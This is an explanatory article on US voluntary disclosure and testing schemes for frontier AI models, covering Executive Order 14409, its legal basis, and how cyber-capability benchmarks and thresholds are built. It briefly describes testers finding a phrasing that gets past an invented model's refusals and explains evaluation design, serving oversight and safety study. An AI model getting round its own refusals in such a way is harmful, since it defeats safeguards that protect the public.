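# Voluntary disclosure and benchmarking regimes for frontier AI models

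## What voluntary disclosure and testing schemes are

Under voluntary disclosure and testing schemes, the companies that build the most capable AI models publish information about the models' risks or let a government examine them, although no law requires the companies to do either. A mandatory regime, by contrast, is backed by a statute or regulation, with penalties for companies that do not comply. The United States has had voluntary schemes in several forms since 2023. The current version is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, and on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a set of promises companies made that September.

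The schemes concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of their time. A model can stop meeting that definition as newer models improve, so a government needs a firmer test to decide which models its scheme covers. Trump's Executive Order 14409 leaves the decision to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who compares a model's hacking abilities with a classified threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". A model that was the world's best at medicine but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

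### What the tests measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A hacking benchmark might hold a hundred programs with known security flaws and award a point for each flaw the model exploits. Because the tasks stay the same, testers can compare this year's model with last year's, or one company's with another's. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help government agencies judge the risks of using models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

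A pre-deployment evaluation is any testing of a model's capabilities or safeguards before the developer releases it. It may include benchmarks and attempts by specialists to make the model misbehave. Capabilities and safeguards need separate tests because a model may be able to write a working attack on a bank's software but refuse when a user asks for one. A capability test measures whether the model can write the attack, and a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get around the refusal.

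Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers did not find it. According to PPC Land (2026), Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations points out that a model may look unremarkable on its own and become a powerful hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and to live systems.

Governments want the results before release because a release is hard to undo. Once anyone can use a model, attackers can too, and the owners of vulnerable software may need weeks to write and install fixes. Another motive is to find offensive uses for the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that a review period gives agencies time to look for these as well as defensive uses. An agency would ask a developer for the same access whether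 it wanted to protect hospitals or build a better weapon.

### Three flows of information

A developer can share information about a new model with the government, trusted partners and the public. Trusted partners are organisations that receive a model before general release, usually to strengthen their own defences. The three recipients may have little in common.

Suppose a company called Halden finishes a model and gives government testers access for thirty days. The model exploits 62 of the 100 flaws in their hacking benchmark, compared with 20 for Halden's previous model. The testers also find an odd way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals. The government can now warn its agencies, repair its own networks and ask Halden to fix the refusals, but under a voluntary regime it cannot order Halden to delay the release.

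In April, Halden gives twenty trusted partners access to the model, including a browser maker and a firm that writes control software for water plants. Each partner runs the model on its own code and gets back a list of flaws to fix. The water-plant firm learns a lot about its own product but almost nothing about the model's overall score or how much the model would help someone make a poison.

In May, Halden puts the model on general sale and publishes a system card, which is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Halden writes in the card that the model refused 99 percent of harmful hacking requests in the company's own tests. Customers can use the card to decide whether to buy, and outside researchers can try to reproduce its results. Neither group sees the government's score of 62 or can tell whether Halden dealt with the odd phrasing.

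Actual launches don't always follow a set process. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its Mythos model to partners in April 2026, before Trump had signed any order on early access. By June, roughly 50 initial partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Developers may deal with more than one government. PPC Land reports that the European Commission had to seek American permission before Anthropic would let it have Mythos. A government may receive either a report or the model itself. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, according to a correction to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The 2026 order instead invites developers to provide access to their models, which lets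 officials run their own tests rather than take the developer's word.

### The bodies involved

Six public bodies recur in any account of these schemes:

- The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian government networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.
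- The US Treasury shares the lead on the voluntary scheme and heads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models uncover, an unusual job for a finance ministry.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tests frontier models and studies their safeguards.
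- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises the European Union's binding rules for general-purpose AI models.

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. On 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its testing agreements of May 2026 use the name CAISI.

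### Three questions about accountability

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can check the explanation and impose consequences. A reader can test any scheme for accountability by asking who owes an explanation, who can check it, and what happens if it is false or missing.

Halden owed the public a system card only because it had promised one. The government's testers could check the 99 percent figure and had found a reason to doubt it, but confidentiality terms might stop them from saying so. The voluntary scheme would impose no penalty if the figure misled people, so any consequence would have to come from customers, the press or a separate law.

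The same questions apply to the government. Its testers might have missed the odd phrasing, or an official who wanted an early launch might have pressured them to call the model harmless. In *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, raised a similar worry that evaluations would become "another political tool that the administration wants to own and wield". In the same article, the security specialist Gary McGraw had the opposite worry, that companies that built their models in secret would be left to police themselves.

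For Executive Order 14409, whose official text is the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the answers are short.

| Question | Asked of the developer | Asked of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes an account? | Only a developer that chooses to take part | The NSA's director decides which models count, with no duty to publish reasons |
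| Who can check it? | Government testers with access to the model | Congress, through its general powers of oversight; developers and researchers, where agencies choose to share assessments |
| What follows if it is false or missing? | The order contains no penalty | The order gives nobody a right to enforce in court |

In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The framework that sets out how the voluntary testing process works was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials had briefed several large developers on it in August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* observed that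 companies outside that briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

### From the 2023 commitments to the December 2026 deadlines

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies promised to test their systems before release and to report publicly on their capabilities and limits, according to The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its duty to share test results.
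- August 2024: NIST reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos and limited it to selected partners.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced pre-deployment testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST.
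- 21 May 2026: The White House called off the signing of a draft order on frontier models at the last minute.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409.
- 12 June 2026: Anthropic disabled two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after the Commerce Department told it to cut off foreign nationals, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.
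- 1 July 2026: Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide again, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
- 1 August 2026: Agencies met their deadline for finishing the testing framework, by a White House official's account to Semafor.
- 29 September 2026: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Accord, which contained four commitments and no dates.
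- 3 December 2026: The six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, though nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out.

### Why Mythos changed the administration's position

The second Trump administration treated AI safety rules as an obstacle for its first fifteen months. Weeks after Trump rescinded Biden's order, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recalled his words after the administration's attitude had changed.

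This changed because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic declined to put on sale. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software.

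Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. That same month, Vance held a call with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes him as alarmed that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments could not handle.

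Those examples partly explain the shift. Under Biden, as Goldman notes, the case for evaluation had relied heavily on arguments about ethics and existential danger, which Trump's advisers distrusted. Vance could now point to a more concrete example, a water plant. The danger also looked like a matter of national security, where even an administration hostile to regulation expects the state to act.

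Dependence on Anthropic made the problem worse. The company alone had decided who could use such a powerful hacking tool, and it was in a legal fight with the government at the time. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios reported that officials nevertheless looked for ways around the government's ban on Anthropic's products so that agencies could use Mythos. OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model with similar abilities, so officials could not treat the problem as limited to Anthropic.

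Mythos was only one of the causes. One of Axios' sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models intended for government use was already in the works before Mythos appeared. Goldman reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, some of them on unreleased models. Mythos brought this existing testing capacity to the attention of the vice president and the Treasury secretary.

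How far the administration moved is open to dispute. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said that officials were studying an order under which developers would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Technology executives and some of Trump's own advisers objected, and the administration dropped the idea. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Washington think tank CSIS doubted that the order would change how developers deal with the government, since most of the major ones already had testing agreements with CAISI. CSIS also judged that Mythos had done very little to alter the administration's overall approach, because the order kept model sharing voluntary and cut the government's period of early access from 90 days in the May draft to 30. CSIS seems right about regulation, but it understates the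 change on testing. In January 2025 the administration had dismissed a duty to share test results as "unnecessarily burdensome", and seventeen months later it was asking for the models themselves. Trump's order does, however, rule out reading that request as authority to require a licence.

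## Choosing the legal instrument

That limit is partly due to the kind of document Trump signed. A government that wants to test AI models before release can collect public pledges, sign a testing agreement with each company, issue an executive order or memorandum, or pass a statute. By the end of September 2026, the Trump administration had a pledge, several agreements and an order, but no statute.

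The Accord is a pledge. At its launch, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A pledge needs only companies willing to sign, and it gives nobody a remedy if a company breaks it.

A testing agreement can be more exact about who handles a model and what they may tell others, but outsiders may struggle to follow it. For example, *White House postpones executive order on AI*, by Gold and Holmes, reports that the announcement of CAISI's latest agreements was no longer on the Commerce Department's website by 21 May.

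The table below separates executive orders by whether a statute authorizes them, because a president can generally bind private companies only with statutory authority.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Signatories, in reputation only | Days or weeks, once companies agree | Nobody, unless a false promise breaks another law | A company stops honouring it |
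| Testing agreement | One company and one agency | Weeks or months | The two parties, as far as the terms allow | Either party withdraws under the terms |
| Executive order or memorandum alone | Federal agencies | Weeks | The president, who can instruct officials | This president or a later one revokes it |
| Executive order using a statute's powers | Agencies, and companies as far as the statute reaches | Weeks for the order, often months for an agency's rules | The agency, with any penalties in the statute | Revocation, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
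| Statute | Anyone Congress names | Months or years | Agencies and courts; private parties if Congress allows it | A new statute, or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional |

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), an introduction for members of Congress, says that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue one, but lawyers accept the power as part of the office. The politics site Good Authority explains that orders govern federal employees directly and private citizens only indirectly. Trump can tell the NSA to build a test, but he needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to make a company take it.

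The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided during the Korean War. In 1952 President Harry Truman ordered the Commerce Secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not stop production. The mill owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had earlier considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle labour disputes.

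Courts still use the scheme that Justice Robert Jackson set out in a separate opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. Where Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on the circumstances.

A president who ordered every AI developer to obtain a licence, with no statute authorising the order, would have uncertain legal authority at best. Lawyers for the developers would probably argue that the president had made a law, which is Congress's job. The American Constitution Society (2025), a progressive legal group, applies that reasoning to any order that creates an obligation or penalty not based on an existing statute or a presidential power.

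The government could also require developers to submit models for review as a condition of government contracts, which some officials wanted, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). This would not cover developers that sell nothing to the government, and it carries its own legal risks. Richards cites a 1996 ruling in which a federal appeals court struck down an order against contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

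A presidential memorandum has much the same legal force as an executive order. Richards found no clear difference in substance, although the title can affect whether the government must publish the document. A president who wants to instruct agencies without publicity may therefore prefer a memorandum.

### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump based the order on the president's general authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", and named no statute that would let him compel developers. The wording in the Federal Register reflects this, using "shall" for officials' actions and "would be able to" for developers' actions.

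Section 2 covers the government's own defences. The Secretary of War and the Committee on National Security Systems must prioritise protecting military and national-security networks. The Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA, must issue directives to strengthen civilian agencies' networks, and the Treasury must form the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House budget office must look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, while the government's personnel office expands cybersecurity hiring.

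Section 3 requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a classified benchmarking process and design the voluntary framework. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department through NIST. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that section 4 creates no new crimes.

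Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. A developer that refuses to take part can therefore still release its model without breaking the order. If an agency demanded a permit, the developer could cite the clause to show that the agency had misread its instructions.

The clause covers only section 3. Congress could still create a licence, and so could an agency with authority under another law, since section 5(a) leaves such authority intact. Section 3(c) offered Anthropic little protection ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department told the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models.

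The order also doesn't say what happens to a developer that declines to take part. Arnold & Porter expects that agencies could use this gap to develop incentives for participation. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become a standard that others must meet. For example, a bank might refuse to buy a model that had skipped the government's review. The developer would then need the review to make the sale, even though no official required it.

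Section 5(b) requires officials to carry out the order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so they can spend only what Congress has provided. Trump could tell CISA to help rural hospitals, but only Congress could give it the money to hire more staff. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that he had earlier cut CISA's funding and workforce significantly. A company that offered its model for testing could find that the agency had too few testers to use the time well, and the agency could give its budget as the reason.

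Congress can also use its control of funding to support an executive order. Richards describes cases in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had approved an order by passing spending laws that recognised it. Funding the testing scheme might strengthen its legal basis, though it would not oblige any developer to join.

Under Section 5(c), no one can sue to enforce the order, because it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity by any party" against the government, its officials or anyone else. Presidents often include such terms. Biden's 2023 order on how agencies write regulations also gave private parties no right to enforce it, according to Sirkovich's *Judicial Review of Agency Noncompliance with Presidential Administrative Orders*.

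Suppose Halden, the invented company from the earlier example, gives the government its model and an official leaks it to a competitor. Trump's order mentions confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but Halden could not sue for a breach of the order. It would have to sue under a signed agreement with the agency or a separate law, such as one on trade secrets. Halden's lawyers should settle the terms of that agreement before the company hands over the model.

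A rural hospital is in an even weaker position. Section 2 directs CISA to help such hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If CISA does nothing, the hospital can complain to the agency or to a member of Congress but cannot ask a judge to enforce the instruction. A citizen who wants to read the unpublished testing framework has no claim under the order either. They could file a Freedom of Information Act request, but that law lets agencies withhold properly classified records.

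Section 5(c) does not rule out all lawsuits. Richards notes that people can challenge what an agency does to carry out an order, and a judge can set the action aside if it conflicts with a statute. A developer whose release an agency had blocked could bring such a case. The hospital would find it much harder, because its complaint is that CISA has done too little, and it would first need some other law that required CISA to act.

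### How 90 days became 30

The administration considered mandatory measures before it settled on a voluntary approach. Besides the FDA-style approval Hassett had described, officials considered a draft order that would have required early government access to new models, according to The Daily Signal. In a poll by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, 82 percent of voters supported that idea.

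On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Axios reported the next day that the draft asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. The leaked text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* was milder. It gave the government "up to 90 days" before the release to trusted partners, so a developer could offer less.

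Gold and Holmes reported that some of the companies involved wanted a period shorter than the maximum, such as 14 days. A three-month wait can put a developer at a disadvantage when competitors release new models every few months. A technology industry source described another worry to Axios, that companies might be unable to share a model with allied governments during the American review so that those governments could run their own safety tests.

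Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. Some of the executives he had invited were already on their way to Washington, according to Fortune (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, had all spoken with him since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

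Gizmodo cites two other explanations reported by Politico. One is that the heads of the largest AI companies could not attend and planned to send deputies. The other is that Sacks had told Trump that developers were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory. The objections to the content seem the more likely cause, since the main change in the next version was a shorter review.

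The order returned within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who worked with Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend, and Sacks joined a White House meeting by phone on Monday 1 June. Trump concluded that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window, approved it that night, and signed the order in private the next day.

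The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only one other notable change, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

The leaked draft supports Cooksey and helps date the industry's other victories. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks pushed for the language against licensing and secured a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. The May draft already contained both, along with sections 5(b) and 5(c). Opponents of regulation had therefore won the argument against mandatory rules before Trump cancelled the ceremony, and the final days of bargaining were mostly about the length of the review.

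### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden based his order of October 2023 on a statute, the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents prioritise defence contracts and direct materials, services and facilities to national defence. Richards recounts that Trump used the same law in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

Section 4.2 of the White House order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon or by automating attacks on software. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing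 operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes.

Developers had to report their training plans and how they protected the work from attackers. They had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and how the holders kept them secure. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which specialists try to find dangerous behaviour or flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power.

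Biden's order required developers to report test results, but not to get permission before releasing a model. A company could report an alarming result and release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. But it could not lawfully refuse to report unless it persuaded a court that the Defense Production Act did not authorize the requirement. Judges would have started with the wording of the Act, as they usually do when a president relies on power granted by Congress.

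Trump revoked many of Biden's directives on his first day in office, which ended the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. The Defense Production Act had given the duty legal force, but a new president could end it because Congress had never written the duty itself into law. The revocation did not alter the Act, so a later president could try to use it the same way.

Presidents have reversed other policies repeatedly over longer periods. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they did not have to join a union. According to Richards, Bill Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. An AI developer that had built a testing team and secure facilities around a government scheme would lose much more with each change than a contractor replacing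 a poster.

### Speed against durability

An executive order was the quickest way to give several agencies a common set of instructions. The Congressional Research Service describes such orders as a direct path for presidents to set policy. Trump signed his eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Senator Josh Hawley's bill for mandatory reviews, introduced the previous September, had not become law by then, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

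A president can revise an executive order quickly, whereas Congress may need years to correct a bad definition in a statute. Speed matters when a new model can find software flaws faster than software makers can repair them. The rules also need to be flexible, because a review designed around hacking may not suit the next dangerous ability.

The same flexibility makes the rules hard to rely on. In less than a month the administration went from discussing required reviews to a 90-day voluntary window, then to no order, and finally to a 30-day window. By the end of June some people in the industry wanted to return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Many technology companies had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach.

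Bypassing legislation also weakens the regime's legitimacy. A statute would have required votes in both houses of Congress, with members on record for or against it, and the public would usually have had a chance to read the bill and object. Instead, a few advisers and executives settled the main terms in private. Ropes & Gray notes that the classified criteria will also not go through the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards.

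The White House has denied that it oversees AI models, calling such oversight "government overreach" in a social media post that the law firm King & Spalding quotes. If agencies begin to reward companies that submit their models, that denial will be hard to sustain, and developers will face pressure that Congress never approved.

The administration has also explored handing some of the work to the industry. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported on a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Such a body might adapt faster than Congress and outlast a change of president, but without a statute it could struggle to discipline a company that refused to join.

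Trump's executive order made sense as an emergency measure, since the government needed to organise its own agencies before it could test anything, but it is a poor basis for a permanent scheme. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Congress should codify the order and make federal review mandatory. These are separate steps. If Congress codified the order unchanged, a future president could no longer cancel the scheme alone, but developers could still decline to take part.

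## Testing capability and setting the threshold

Officials need a test to identify which models the scheme covers, whether or not Congress codifies it. Executive Order 14409 calls for a test of hacking ability, but the one the agencies built is classified. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have published a good deal about their own tests, however, and the NSA probably faces the same problems they do.

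### Building a cyber benchmark

The designers first have to state the harm that worries them. A useful statement specifies the attacker, the target and the help available, because "good at hacking" is too vague to test. For example, a person with little training might use a model to take over a water company's office network, with no human expert to step in when the model gets stuck.

Next, the designers choose tasks to represent that harm. The cheapest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a piece of text (the flag) that testers have hidden there. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI's suite of short tasks covers web attacks, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

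Other tasks give the model a known flaw and require it to produce a working attack. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 of these tasks, all using flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how far each model got, from making V8 crash to running code of the attacker's choice.

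Someone attacking the water company would have to move from machine to machine, often in dozens of steps, rather than break a single program. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a simulated network with its own computers, services and weaknesses. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and a 32-step route from first access to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

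Testing a model on a cyber range comes closer to real harm than a capture-the-flag task does, but it produces little data for the money. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for one attempt at the range and 2.5 million for an easier capture-the-flag task, so one range attempt can use as much computing as forty attempts at the easier task. A government that wants both realism and precise scores has to pay for both kinds of test.

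The testers then decide which tools the model gets, whether it can reach the internet, how many tokens it may use and how many attempts it gets. They also choose the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to other programs. For a capability test, they switch off the safeguards if they can, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do.

A score can count complete successes or give credit for partial progress. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The average is better for tracking improvement in capability because it rises long before a model can finish. Complete successes measure harm more closely, although an intruder who stalled at step 22 of a real attack might already have read the company's email.

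Testers also need to know how people do on the same tasks. AISI measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would take, and works out the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its earlier estimate of 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer estimate implies nearly sixfold growth in a year, rather than nearly threefold. AISI later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

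Officials can set the threshold only after that. They have to use judgment, not a formula, to decide how much help to an attacker is too much. OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold in words. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws and invent attacks that use them against "many well-protected systems" without human direction. People can disagree about what "many" and "well-protected" mean. A pass mark leaves less room for disagreement, but it ties the decision to particular tasks.

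Officials could set the threshold by testing a model whose effects they have already seen. Mythos Preview has found thousands of flaws in real software, so they could give it the classified tasks and set the threshold slightly below its score. Some statutes use training compute instead, which is easier to measure but a rougher guide to capability.

A fixed pass mark would soon cover many models. UK AISI and CAISI reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones by July. If officials kept raising the mark so that it covered only the most capable models, they would stop reviewing models as capable as the one that prompted the order. They could reasonably do that once defenders had caught up, but not just because a newer model scored higher.

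### When a score is close to the threshold

Suppose the threshold is 60 percent, and the next model from Halden, the invented company, solves 26 of 40 independent tasks. Its score is 65 percent, so it seems to be over the line. But the 40 tasks are only a sample of those that the testers could have written, and with another 40 the model might have done better or worse. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual approximation of a 95 percent interval is:

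*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate of Halden's model is about 50 to 80 percent. If the testers repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 in 100 of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate. A threshold of 60 percent lies well inside Halden's interval, so the test doesn't establish whether the model's true success rate is above or below the threshold.

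If the model had solved 260 of 400 tasks, its score would still be 65 percent, but the interval would run from about 60.3 to 69.7 percent, narrowly excluding the threshold. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks make it only about three times narrower.

Running the original 40 tasks ten times each would not have the same effect, because the testers would learn a lot about those tasks but very little about any others. Using closely related tasks has a similar drawback. UK AISI and CAISI based the overall cyber score of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on ExploitBench alone, so the score has a wider interval than other models' scores.

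A government that cannot write 400 good tasks should decide in advance whether to cover a model when any part of its interval is above the threshold, or only when all of it is. Covering a harmless model by mistake seems less serious than missing a dangerous one. Under the order, the harmless model's developer can decline the review, while the dangerous model could reach the public without the government having looked at it. A model like Halden's should therefore count as covered, or at least get more tests.

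The number of attempts matters as much as the number of tasks. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each task in a single attempt. If attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. The model would therefore score about 10 percent with one attempt per task and 65 percent with ten. If the threshold were 60 percent, whether the order covered the model would depend on how many attempts the test allowed.

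The right rule depends on the harm. A criminal scanning thousands of neglected websites can fail nine times and lose almost nothing, but an intruder at a bank may be locked out after one clumsy attempt. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail the same way every time.

To compare models that took different sets of tasks, UK AISI and CAISI use a method inspired by item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate a candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. On their scale, a 400-point rise multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50 percent chance of solving a task would have about a 91 percent chance after that rise.

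### How the NSA designates a model

Section 3(a) of the order assigns several agencies to build the classified benchmark, but the Director of the NSA makes the determination. The Federal Register text requires the director to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Department of War officials, but gives none of them a veto.

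The drafting is a little unclear about what the director determines. The phrase "such a determination" follows a sentence about setting the threshold and could refer only to that. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, on its blog WSGR Data Advisor, reads it as also letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies. That reading makes sense, since somebody has to apply the threshold.

A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The order doesn't specify how much access the testers need to decide, or how soon they must reply. They may share their assessment with the developer "as appropriate", which allows them to withhold some or all of it. If they find that the model qualifies, the developer can offer the government the period of early access.

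The director can probably also designate a model whose developer has not opted in, because nothing in section 3(a) requires consent. Only section 3(b), on the framework for cooperation, depends on the developer's choice. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* cites Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, as saying that a developer can decline the program but not the label.

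Koopman is right about the text, but the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model if the developer refused to hand it over. After release, the agency could buy access, or download the model if the developer had published the weights. But a closed model on public sale normally has its safeguards on, so without the developer's cooperation the NSA might get refusals and underrate the model's full ability.

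The order attaches no duty to the label, but the label could matter under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor describes a covered frontier model as a strong candidate for export controls. It also says there is little room to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order contains no public standard.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it. Its paper *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, 2026) proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the assessment, while government agencies make the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess and already have secure buildings and technical staff.

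Liu's plan would let a second group of experts catch mistakes. It would also address some of the doubts raised by Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell, who said in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff for the work. But the centres Liu names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the developers but much less so of the agency whose judgment they were checking.

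### What CAISI and AISI found in 2026

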